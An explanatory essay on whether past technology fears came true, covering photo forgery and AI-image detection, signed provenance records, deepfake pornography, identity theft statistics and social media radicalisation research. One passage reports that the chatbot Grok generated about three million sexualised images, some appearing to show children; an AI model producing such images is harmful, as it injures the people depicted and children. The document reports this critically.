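Kelly predicted that engineers would build machines to judge whether a photograph was real, and to some extent they did. One method looks for copying by dividing a picture into thousands of small overlapping squares and searching for pairs that match too closely, as the puffs in Hajj's smoke did. Another resembles the noise comparison Carpenter described in 1985, but looks for the faint pattern that each camera's sensor leaves on its pictures. Shrinking or heavily compressing a picture weakens both kinds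 of evidence. An AI-made image may also contain no pasted part to find, because the program generated the whole scene.

People do poorly without such tools. Nightingale and colleagues showed 707 volunteers ten photographs each, half of them altered. The changes included whitened teeth, an added boat and a face flipped so that the light fell on the wrong side. Volunteers typically spent half a minute on each picture. They recognised about 60% of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected about 28% of the originals. Guessing would have produced 50% for both.

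The common advice to look for wrong shadows doesn't help much. In seven later experiments, Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019, *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*) found that people were better at spotting larger errors but poor at it overall.

Studies of how well people can identify AI-made pictures have produced widely varying results. Accuracy was close to guessing in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), but volunteers in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) were right most of the time. Accuracy in the experiment by Tan and colleagues fell between the two.

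| Experiment | People | Pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | 165 | Real photographs and hard-to-spot images from Midjourney | 54% |
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | 1,664 | Real portraits and portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% |
| Tan and colleagues | 136 | Real photographs of the kind used in civil disputes and AI versions of them | 65% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of pictures. Pavão deliberately picked difficult cases, while the portraits came from image generators that newer ones have since overtaken. Tan and colleagues collected 200 real photographs of things like spoiled food, broken screens and dented cars. An AI model described each one, including flaws such as poor lighting, and six generators turned the descriptions into 1,200 fakes. On images from the two strongest generators, people were right 48.5%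 and 51.0% of the time, no better than chance.

Tan and colleagues also tested four general-purpose AI models as detectors. None called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. If 100 of 1,000 insurance photographs were such fakes, the models would catch about six. Of the 994 pictures that passed, 94 would still be fake, or 9.5%, compared with 10% before the test. Specialised detectors have achieved nearly perfect scores on some benchmarks, but they become less accurate on images from new generators with very different designs.

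### Signed records

Another approach is to give genuine pictures a history that anyone can check, which Mitchell thought digital pictures lacked. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera that supports the standard calculates a short code from the image data that would change if even one pixel changed. The camera adds details such as the time and the device, then signs the whole record with a secret key, much as DKIM signs an email. Editing software can add a signed note of each change. A newspaper or reader can then check the signatures against published certificates.

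A picture's signed record is easy to lose. A screenshot can remove it, and many apps strip it when someone uploads the picture. MacRumors pointed out that a screenshot also removed the simpler tag that Google's phones added to pictures altered with AI. A missing record will mean little until most genuine pictures have one. A California law passed in 2025 is meant to speed up adoption by requiring large platforms to show such records from January 2027 and camera makers to offer them from 2028.

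A valid signature also doesn't show that the scene was what it seemed. Gahan was still setting up his equipment when the camels first walked past the pyramids, so he paid for them to walk past again. A modern camera would have signed that picture normally. Someone could also display a fake on a very good screen and photograph it. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon had to revoke its certificates.

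### Harms that verification does not stop

The easiest way to deceive people with a photograph is to take a real picture of one flood or war and say it shows another. Forensic tests find nothing wrong because the picture hasn't been edited. Fact-checkers often catch these false claims with a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies online. But the method doesn't work on a new AI-made image, which has no earlier copies.

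Writers in the 1980s thought of sexual fakes mainly as a way to deceive a court or ruin a politician, as in the case of the imaginary lawyer whose client was a rich man in a motel room. Most of the victims have been women, and viewers often know that the images are fake. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. Proving that such a picture is false does little for the woman in it, because the humiliation comes from people making it and passing it around without her consent. Court authentication rules and "AI-generated" labels would not prevent that.

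Journalists were reporting on deepfake pornography by late 2017, but publishing it was not a federal crime in the United States until the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which covers both real and AI-made intimate images. Since May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps only after the image has been published and the victim has found it.

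Meanwhile the tools became much easier to use. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that the chatbot Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Soon afterwards, a British law took effect that made it an offence to create such images of adults without their consent.

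People can also dismiss real evidence against them as fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend". The tactic is older than deepfakes. In January 1989 American fighters shot down two Libyan jets, and the US ambassador to the United Nations held up blurred photographs to show that the Libyan jets had been armed. Mitchell recounts that his Libyan counterpart called the pictures fabricated and "directed in the Hollywood manner", without needing to show how anyone had faked them.

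The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether such denials work. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but not when they had watched a video of it. That suggests people still treated video as strong evidence. But the researchers ran the surveys between 2020 and 2022, before most people could make a convincing fake themselves.

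## Did identity theft become the epidemic people feared?

As people had feared, identity theft became far more common than officials were saying in 2002, but most victims lost little or nothing. American law had already put most of the cost on banks and card companies, which gave them a strong reason to catch thieves quickly. The fears were more accurate for a minority of victims, who still lose thousands of dollars or spend months sorting out the damage.

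### Stolen cards and stolen names

A thief who copies a credit card number and buys a television has misused an existing account. The charge appears on the owner's next statement, and the owner can dispute it. A thief who knows someone's name, date of birth and Social Security number can do more harm by borrowing money in that person's name from a lender the victim has never dealt with. The bills may go to the thief's address, so the victim may not learn of the debt until a bank refuses them a mortgage. Thieves also use stolen names to get medical care, claim tax refunds or mislead the police after an arrest.

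Official figures usually count all of this as identity theft. The Federal Trade Commission's *Identity Theft Survey Report* (2003), based on telephone interviews with 4,057 adults that spring, found that 4.6% had discovered in the past year that they were victims, which implies 9.9 million people nationwide. Only a third of the victims had new accounts opened or other frauds committed in their name, but those cases accounted for $32.9 billion of the $47.6 billion that thieves obtained. Thieves took an average of $10,200 in those cases, compared with $2,100 when they misused only existing accounts.

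Multiplying all 9.9 million victims by $10,200, the average for the more serious crime alone, inflates the total to $101 billion, more than twice the survey's figure. Senator Dianne Feinstein's figures from 2002, $18,000 and up to two years to recover, fit only the worst cases. In the FTC survey, the median theft was between $500 and $999, and the median time to resolve the problems was between a week and a month.

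### The "fastest growing" crime

Until 1996 no American state treated identity theft as a separate crime. Congress made it a federal crime in 1998 and told the FTC to collect complaints about it. Complaints doubled to about 162,000 in 2002, the year of John Ashcroft's "fastest growing" remark. They rose another 33% to 215,000 in 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). When the FTC published its survey in September 2003, Howard Beales, the head of its consumer protection bureau, called the numbers "the real thing."

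Complaints also rise with publicity, and even 215,000 would be only about 2% of the victims the survey implied. Ashcroft's upper estimate of 700,000 victims a year was also much too low. The survey implied about 14 times as many, or more than four times as many counting only new accounts and other frauds.

The survey was a better test of growth because it asked victims when they had discovered the crime. The number who discovered it in the past year was 41% higher than in the year before. But most of the growth was in the misuse of existing credit cards, which rose 71%, while new accounts and other frauds hardly changed. People probably forget a small card fraud sooner than a loan taken out in their name, which would make card fraud seem to have grown faster than it did.

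### Two decades of surveys

The FTC ran a second survey in 2006, which asked about thefts discovered in 2005. In 2008 the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), the Justice Department's statistical agency, began asking about identity theft in its much larger crime survey. The table below shows losses per adult to account for population growth. The losses are in 2021 prices, adjusted using the US consumer price index, and rounded to the nearest $10.

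| Survey | Victims | Share of adults | Total losses | Losses per adult | Victims who paid nothing themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2003 | 9.9 million | 4.6% | $47.6 billion | $330 | 63% |
| FTC, 2005 | 8.3 million | 3.7% | $15.6 billion | $100 | More than 50% |
| BJS, 2008 | 11.7 million over two years | 5% over two years | $17.3 billion over two years | $50 a year | 77% |
| BJS, 2012 | 16.6 million | 7% | $24.7 billion | $120 | 86% |
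| BJS, 2018 | 23 million | 9% | $15.1 billion | $60 | – |
| BJS, 2021 | 23.9 million | 9% | $16.4 billion | $60 | 88% |

The apparent collapse in losses between 2003 and 2005 is weak evidence of a real decline. The Federal Trade Commission's *2006 Identity Theft Survey Report* (2007) explains that interviewers in the earlier survey recorded the value of each theft only as a range, such as $100 to $499, and analysts then used the midpoint. They also counted the full loss twice when a thief used a couple's joint account. Even the fall in the share of adults who were victims, from 4.6% to 3.7%, could be due to chance.

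At the time, though, the problem seemed to be shrinking. The research firm Javelin counted 10.1 million victims in 2003 and 8.4 million in 2007, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Identity Theft Surveys and Studies*. But an analyst at the consultancy Gartner told SC Magazine that identity theft was a bigger problem than the FTC's second survey indicated.

The BJS figures suggest that any decline didn't last. They are not directly comparable with the FTC's, because the BJS includes 16- and 17-year-olds, and its 2008 survey covered two years, as NCJRS, a federal reference service on criminal justice, notes. But the later surveys each covered one year. The number of victims was 17.6 million in 2014, according to infoDOCKET's *New Report and Data* (2015), and 26 million, or one in ten, in 2016, according to Lohr, in *Who Experienced Identity Theft in 2016?*

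In 2021 the BJS stopped counting failed attempts and began asking separately about email and social media accounts, and *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) warns against comparing the results with earlier ones. For 3.9 million victims, the latest incident involved only an email or social media account. Without them, the total would be about 20 million, or 7.6% of adults, still well above the FTC's 4.6%.

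New-account and other frauds, the more serious form of the crime, did not grow in the same way. They affected 1.5% of adults in the 2003 survey and 0.8% in 2005. The matching categories in *Victims of Identity Theft, 2018* (Harrell, 2021) add up to about 0.9% for 2018, and the same categories add up to 1.4% for 2021. Most of the long-term growth was therefore in the misuse of existing accounts, where victims are best protected.

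Identity theft was still a very large crime. Losses from it in 2012 were more than $10 billion higher than those from all other property crimes in the BJS survey, according to the BJS announcement quoted in beSpacific's *Victims Of Identity Theft, 2012*. Truman and Tapp's *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (2026) estimates that American households suffered 14.9 million property crimes, including burglary, car theft and vandalism, in 2025. That is fewer than the number of people who had their identity stolen in 2021.

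### How one answer can add $10 billion

The loss totals are much less reliable than the numbers of victims. Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley explained why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. Suppose a survey questions 1,000 adults in a country of 200 million, so each answer represents 200,000 people. Forty are victims, of whom 39 lost $500 each. Their losses scale up to 39 × $500 × 200,000 = $3.9 billion.

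The remaining victim reports a loss of $50,000, which adds $10 billion to the national estimate and brings it to $13.9 billion. One person's answer now accounts for 72% of the total. If that person really lost $5,000, the total should have been $4.9 billion. Understatements by other people can't cancel out such an error, because nobody can report losing less than nothing. Even if all the other victims had reported only half of what they lost, the total would have been $3.9 billion too low.

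Similarly, in the FTC's second survey, one person reported a theft of $999,999 but turned out to be describing stolen intellectual property. Another reported $485,000, which didn't fit the rest of the interview. The FTC left out both answers and estimated total losses at $15.6 billion. Including the $485,000 would have raised the total to $27.9 billion. According to Florêncio and Herley, including both would have added $37.3 billion, more than tripling the estimate. The FTC had not excluded such answers in 2003.

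A survey's estimate of losses may be unreliable if the average is far above the median. Average American household wealth is about four times the median, and Florêncio and Herley argued that surveys of anything more unequal would need impractically large samples. In the 2021 BJS survey, the average loss was $1,160 and the median was $200, a ratio of nearly six. The survey's total of $16.4 billion therefore also needs caution, although BJS questions far more people than the FTC did.

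Surveys can overcount victims. In *Testing Questions to Measure Cybercrimes on Three Supplements*, Cantor, Giambo and colleagues (2026) tried out survey questions on the web, and many more people than expected reported crimes. Follow-up interviews showed that some of them were describing spam or telemarketing calls.

Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer a survey about crime. If 5% of people are victims, and 60% of victims but only 40% of everyone else respond, 7.3% of respondents will be victims. The BJS's 2016 survey had a response rate of 61%, so this kind of bias is possible. But it would affect the trend only if it changed from one survey to the next.

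### Why most victims paid nothing

The most important protection predated the alarm: since 1970, American law has limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. A 1978 law also protects bank accounts and debit cards, but customers can lose more if they are slow to report the theft. According to the 2003 survey, thieves obtained $47.6 billion, but victims paid only about $5 billion themselves. The public, including victims, presumably pays some of the rest through higher bank fees and prices.

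The later figures fit these laws. In 2003, almost three-quarters of people whose only loss was through an existing credit card paid nothing themselves. By 2021 the share was 91%, compared with about 81% for bank accounts, where the law protects customers less.

Because card companies bore most of the losses, they had reason to watch for unusual spending. A monitoring program scores each payment by how much it differs from the customer's habits and how closely it resembles earlier frauds. For example, a card normally used for groceries in Ohio might suddenly be used to buy three laptops in another country.

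Even an accurate fraud-detection program raises many false alarms. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the program catches 80% of frauds while wrongly flagging 0.5% of genuine payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it would flag 80 frauds and about 500 genuine purchases. If the bank refused them all, it would block about six genuine purchases for every fraud it stopped, so it often makes sense to message the customer to check whether they made the payment.

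Among people whose existing accounts had been misused, 20% first learned of it from a bank or card company in 2003. By 2018 the figure was 46%, according to Harrell. In 2021 it was 27%, but the new survey questions left out failed attempts, which are often the cases that banks catch, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean monitoring had become worse.

Early discovery seems to limit the damage. In the FTC's 2003 survey, thieves obtained $5,000 or more in 11% of cases that victims discovered within five months, and in 44% of those that took six months or more to discover. The speed of discovery can't explain the whole difference, because loans taken out in a victim's name are larger and harder to notice than card fraud.

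The alarm therefore overestimated the hazard to ordinary cardholders, since the law already protected them, and monitoring was mostly ordinary adaptation.

### Chips, freezes and breach notices

The data on a card's magnetic stripe stays the same, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a different code for each purchase, and an old code is useless. American shops were slow to adopt chip readers until October 2015, when the card networks changed their rules. If a thief then used a counterfeit of a chip card in a shop that could not read chips, the shop usually bore the loss instead of the bank.

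Chips don't stop a thief from opening a new account, but a credit freeze does, because it keeps a credit bureau from showing a person's file to new lenders, and most lenders won't lend without it. States began to introduce freezes in the early 2000s, and a federal law made them free nationwide in 2018, after a huge data breach at the credit bureau Equifax. Freezes are a clearer example than chips of prevention prompted by warnings, since credit bureaus make money by sharing files and had little reason to offer freezes themselves. But few victims use them. In 2021, 7% of victims contacted a credit bureau and 56% of those requested a freeze, which is about 4% of all victims.

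Lawmakers also required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. California's law took effect in 2003, and every state now has one. A notice lets people watch their accounts or freeze their credit, and the embarrassment of sending it gives companies a reason to improve their security.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) measured the laws' effect using identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. States passed their laws in different years, so the study could compare changes in complaints between states that had a law and states that did not yet have one. For example, if complaints rose 20% in a state with a new law and 26% elsewhere, the estimate would be that the law kept complaints about 5% lower than they would otherwise have been.

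"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. It also estimated that breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts. If that share holds for all identity theft, the laws prevented at most about 2% of it. A 2008 draft of the paper, which used fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect.

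The true effect could be larger. People who receive a notice may be more likely to discover a theft and complain about it, which would make the laws look less effective. And if one state's law leads a national company to improve its security, customers in every state benefit, including those in the states the researchers used for comparison.

A later study by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari, described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, compared each state that passed a notification law with a weighted mix of states that had not yet passed one. Kesari pointed out that the laws differ widely, for instance in whether individuals can sue and how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone. So an average across all of them could hide some that work well. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws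 work "far from settled".

People who receive breach notices are more likely to be victims of identity theft. In 2021, 24% of victims had received a notice in the previous year, compared with 11% of other people, according to NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies. Since 9% of people overall were victims, these figures imply that about 18% of people who received a notice were victims, compared with 8% of those who did not. Some of the thefts may have happened before the breach, so the figures don't show how many thefts breaches caused.

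### What got past the defences

Chips made cards harder to counterfeit, but a thief shopping online needs only the card's details. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Some of the rise was probably due to thieves switching to remote fraud, although online shopping was also growing quickly. The ways thieves got personal information also changed. In 2003, about half of the victims who knew how their information had been taken blamed a lost or stolen item, such as a wallet or a letter. By 2021, only 11% of such victims said the thief had found or stolen it from a place such as a wallet, home or mailbox, while 38% blamed an online purchase, a scam message or call, or access to a device.

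Some thieves combine a real Social Security number with an invented name and date of birth, then build up a credit history for a person who doesn't exist. The FTC warned in its second survey that interviews with consumers might miss these synthetic identities, because the person whose number was used may never find out. The lender still loses money, so the surveys probably understate the more serious kind of identity theft.

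During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments needed to pay unemployment benefits quickly, often with few checks on who was applying. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud had taken $100 billion to $135 billion from the unemployment programmes, though not all of it involved stolen identities. Even the lower figure is six times the total losses in the BJS's 2021 survey.

This fraud does seem to show up in the number of victims. The number of people whose latest incident involved only the misuse of their details to get things like benefits, tax refunds or jobs rose from 635,000 in 2018 to 1.6 million in 2021. But only 19% of them reported any loss, since the thief had usually taken the money from someone else. State agencies had less reason than card companies to catch thieves early, because taxpayers bore the cost and officials faced more pressure to pay quickly.

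A small share of victims suffer harm much closer to what Feinstein described. Among people with new accounts or other frauds in their name, the FTC's second survey found that the worst-affected 5% had spent at least 1,200 hours dealing with the problems, or 30 weeks of full-time work. In 2021, victims of new-account fraud in which the thief obtained money lost an average of $3,430 before any reimbursement. That year, 17.5% of all new-account victims found the experience severely distressing, compared with 5% of credit card victims. *Over a Quarter of Identity Crime Victims Hit by Multiple Incidents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that nearly 26% of victims had faced more than one incident in a year. That figure comes from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a charity that helps victims, so it may overrepresent people with serious problems.

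The Identity Theft Resource Center (2026) reported in October that scams were causing more trauma than traditional identity theft, along with "life-changing financial losses". In many scams the criminal persuades the victim to send the money. The American limits on liability generally cover only payments the customer did not authorise, so a bank that must refund charges made with a stolen card number may owe nothing to someone tricked into transferring their savings.

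## Did social media algorithms radicalise the public?

Social media algorithms probably haven't radicalised the public at large. Most of the people researchers have observed watching extremist videos on YouTube were already interested in them, and experiments that altered people's feeds changed their politics only slightly or not at all. But most of the good measurements were made after 2019, the year YouTube began recommending fewer such videos. Social media has also contributed to violence against minorities, a much more serious harm than the best-known American warnings described.

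People who say that algorithms radicalise the public may mean at least three things:

- Recommendations lead ordinary users to extreme material that they would not have looked for.
- Feeds make whole populations more polarised, either because opinions move further apart or because each side comes to dislike the other more. Political scientists call the dislike affective polarisation.
- Platforms help people who are already drawn to extremism to find an audience and one another.

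### The rabbit hole

During the 2016 election campaign, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies to check some quotations. YouTube then began recommending white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon recommended videos claiming that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Tufekci (2018) explained that Google earned more from advertising the longer people watched, and that its algorithm seemed to have learned that extreme material kept them watching.

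Morris (2018) reported Tufekci's essay the next day in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* and called the exercise unscientific. Tufekci had admitted that good data were hard to get because Google was reluctant to share any. She also called the situation "unacceptable but not inevitable", so her warning allowed that the company could be made to change.

The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) describes the case of Caleb Cain, a college dropout from West Virginia. He was broke and depressed in late 2014 when YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk show host who also campaigned against feminism. Cain moved on to other right-wing creators and, after the 2016 election, to openly white nationalist ones. He gave the reporter a log of more than 12,000 videos he had watched, nearly 4,000 of them in 2016. In 2018 YouTube began recommending left-wing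 creators who had copied the style of the right-wing ones, and their videos helped change his mind.

Cain's log shows that someone can follow such a path, but not how many people do. YouTube officials told the reporter that their own tests had found that, on average, people who watched an extreme video were then recommended more moderate ones. They would not share the data.

### How people reached extreme videos

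Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for people like Cain in 72 million comments on 349 channels. They compared mainstream media channels with three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "Alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but rejected the label, and the "Alt-right" openly promoted them.

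The researchers then followed people who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos. Of the 2017 commenters they could still track a year later, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, had gone on to comment on Alt-right videos. Under 5% of people who had commented only on mainstream media channels did the same. About 40% of the people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had started out on the milder channels.

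This is good evidence that people moved, but it doesn't show why. Ribeiro and colleagues could not recover the recommendations these people had seen. Instead, they collected two million unpersonalised recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated users who clicked on them at random. A simulated user who started from an Alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, this happened about once in 2,000 attempts.

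People who comment are also unusually keen viewers. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019 to see what everyone else watched. In a typical month, only about one person in 2,000 got most of their YouTube news from far-right channels. That group shrank slightly after the end of 2016, although far-right videos rose from 0.17% of all viewing in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019.

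Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that far-right videos were no more common late in a YouTube viewing session than early on, and no more common in longer sessions than in shorter ones. Both patterns would be expected if recommendations were pulling people towards the far right. The page people visited just before a far-right video was an outside website in 41% of cases, another YouTube video in 36% and YouTube's home page in 8%. Recommendations could therefore explain up to about 44% of far-right views, or somewhat more if people had several tabs open. By the same calculation, they could explain up to about 51% of views of mainstream left-leaning videos.

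A test within single sessions would miss a drift as slow as Cain's. The monthly records are better for detecting slow change, and in them most people kept to the same kind of news from one month to the next. About 4% of those who mainly watched right-wing channels had moved to the far right a month later, compared with about 1% of those who mainly watched centrist ones. Small monthly flows can add up over several years, although people were also leaving the far right.

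The browsing records did not include recommendations that people ignored. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension to record both what YouTube recommended and what people watched. It followed 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. About 85% of the views came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. The heaviest viewers tended to be people who had expressed strong hostility towards women in a survey two years earlier.

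Chen and colleagues also defined the "rabbit hole" strictly enough to count cases of it. They started with every time someone followed a recommendation to an extremist channel or an "alternative" one, meaning a channel that tried to make discredited views respectable. They then removed cases that did not fit Tufekci's description.

| Condition, added to those above | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
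|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Rabbit holes were therefore very rare as a share of viewing. But 3% of American adults is nearly eight million people. For 1% of participants, equivalent to about 2.6 million adults, the recommendation led to an extremist channel. These figures are only a rough guide, because watching one such video does not mean adopting its views and the extension did not cover phones.

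### What would people have watched anyway?

Someone who follows YouTube's recommendations to far-right videos might have found more extreme ones on their own. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested this with automated accounts. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the "up next" video, one took a random video from the sidebar and one took a random video from the home page.

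On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. When accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the home page after 90.

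These results support what YouTube officials had said in 2019. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who had led the study of commenters, also worked on this one. Brown's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) quotes him as writing that anyone who clicked on recommendations at random "probably would consume less radical content". YouTube's short videos may work similarly. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) describes a study in which the algorithm tended to move viewers of political clips on to entertainment.

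Tests have produced different results. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment with 100,000 automated accounts, from which researchers argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content. Both findings could be true, because YouTube may offer a right-wing viewer extreme videos, but fewer than that viewer would have chosen.

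The experiment with copied histories has a more serious gap, because it starts from the tastes the real person already had. Suppose that recommendations in 2015 gave someone a taste for far-right videos, and that by 2022 he was searching for them himself. The researchers ran the experiment in early 2023, so it would show the algorithm of that time moderating his viewing, but would not detect that earlier recommendations had shaped his taste. Tufekci raised this possibility with her comparison to a restaurant that changes its customers' tastes.

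### The change of 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning those that came close to breaking its rules. According to Chen and colleagues, it later claimed that people were spending 50% less time on borderline videos and harmful misinformation that it had recommended, and 70% less on those from channels they did not subscribe to. A group that included Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer and one of Tufekci's sources, estimated that by early 2020 YouTube was recommending conspiracy videos about 40% less often than before the change.

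The browser extension and automated account studies both came after this change, so their results could mean either that YouTube had fixed a serious problem or that there had never been one. If the 70% cut YouTube reported left rabbit holes at 0.01% of video visits in 2020, they would have been about 0.03% before it. The share of people affected might have been as high as 10% instead of 3%. These rough estimates assume that rabbit holes fell in line with viewing time and that YouTube's definition of a borderline video matched the researchers' lists of channels, neither of which anyone has shown.

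The browsing records from 2016 to 2018 are better evidence about the old algorithm, because they come from the period that worried Tufekci. They are evidence against the idea that it was sending large numbers of people to the far right. They are less informative about the few who did go, because they leave out phones and do not show what YouTube recommended. Some people may also have changed their views before the measurements began. Chen and colleagues point out that anyone YouTube had already led to extremist channels by 2019 might have appeared in their data as a loyal subscriber, and nobody can now rerun the old algorithm to check.

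YouTube's change looks more like prevention prompted by warnings than anything email providers did about spam, although how much harm it prevented is unknown. Unlike the card companies, which lost money to identity thieves, YouTube earned money from extra viewing, whatever people watched. Current and former employees told The New York Times that the company's leaders had been obsessed with keeping people watching and rarely asked whether the algorithm was spreading hateful material. Advertisers gave YouTube a commercial reason to act, and some had withdrawn in 2017 after their advertisements appeared beside extremist videos, but they were also reacting to press reports.

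### Experiments with feeds

Ordinary feeds could increase polarisation without drawing anyone into increasingly extreme content, by making millions of people slightly angrier or more partisan. Researchers can test this by changing what people see and then asking about their politics.

Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some were offered three more from the same side and one from the other, while the rest were offered two from each. In the last experiment, the researchers assigned people to a series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

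The largest study of real feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For three months, academics working with Meta, which owns both, replaced some users' ranked feeds with one that showed the newest posts first.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a similar experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

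*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that reordered posts on X without changing the platform's algorithm. The researchers' browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For a week in the summer of 2024, it moved these posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others. Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

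| Experiment | Change | Feelings about the other party | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided recommendations | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked feed off | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed off | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed on | No detectable effect | More conservative |
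| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer | – |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder | – |

The effects that appeared were small. Among people who used X's chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Piccardi and colleagues equate a change of about two degrees with three years of rising hostility between American parties, but the margin of error was also about two degrees, so the true effect could have been close to zero.

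Part of the conflict comes from what each experiment changed. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds others, along with many posts unrelated to politics. Piccardi and colleagues cut hostile posts by 91% and left most other posts unchanged. An outside researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre thought this difference explained the mixed results, because changing how much people see of each political side often has little effect, while targeting hostility has a measurable one. The researcher also warned that the study took place during the most heated phase of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

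That experiment shows that hostile posts can affect people's feelings, but not that X's algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. Gauthier and colleagues compared the two feeds and found no such effect. They did find that opinions about current issues changed, and the University of St.Gallen, where one of them works, suggests that such opinions shift more easily than party loyalty.

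The ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. Those accounts' posts would still appear if people returned to the chronological feed, which may explain why switching the algorithm on and off had different effects. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off, like the one on Facebook, could therefore miss an earlier effect. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways that made them easier to influence.

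The Facebook result has another weakness. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, while the experiment was running. They estimated that these changes cut the share of misinformation in the ordinary feed by about a quarter. The experiment may therefore have compared a chronological feed with a ranked one that contained less misinformation than usual. This objection is reasonable, but it can't explain why switching off X's algorithm in 2023 also made no difference.

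Older evidence also suggests a limited effect. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the midterm elections. The participants' opinions on political issues became somewhat less polarised, but their feelings about the other party did not detectably change. Other economists found that polarisation in the United States between 1996 and 2016 had risen most among older people, who used the internet least. Hostility between parties has fallen in several rich countries since the 1980s, although social media spread there too. Feeds may have added to American polarisation, but something else must have caused much of it.

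### Rare and slow effects

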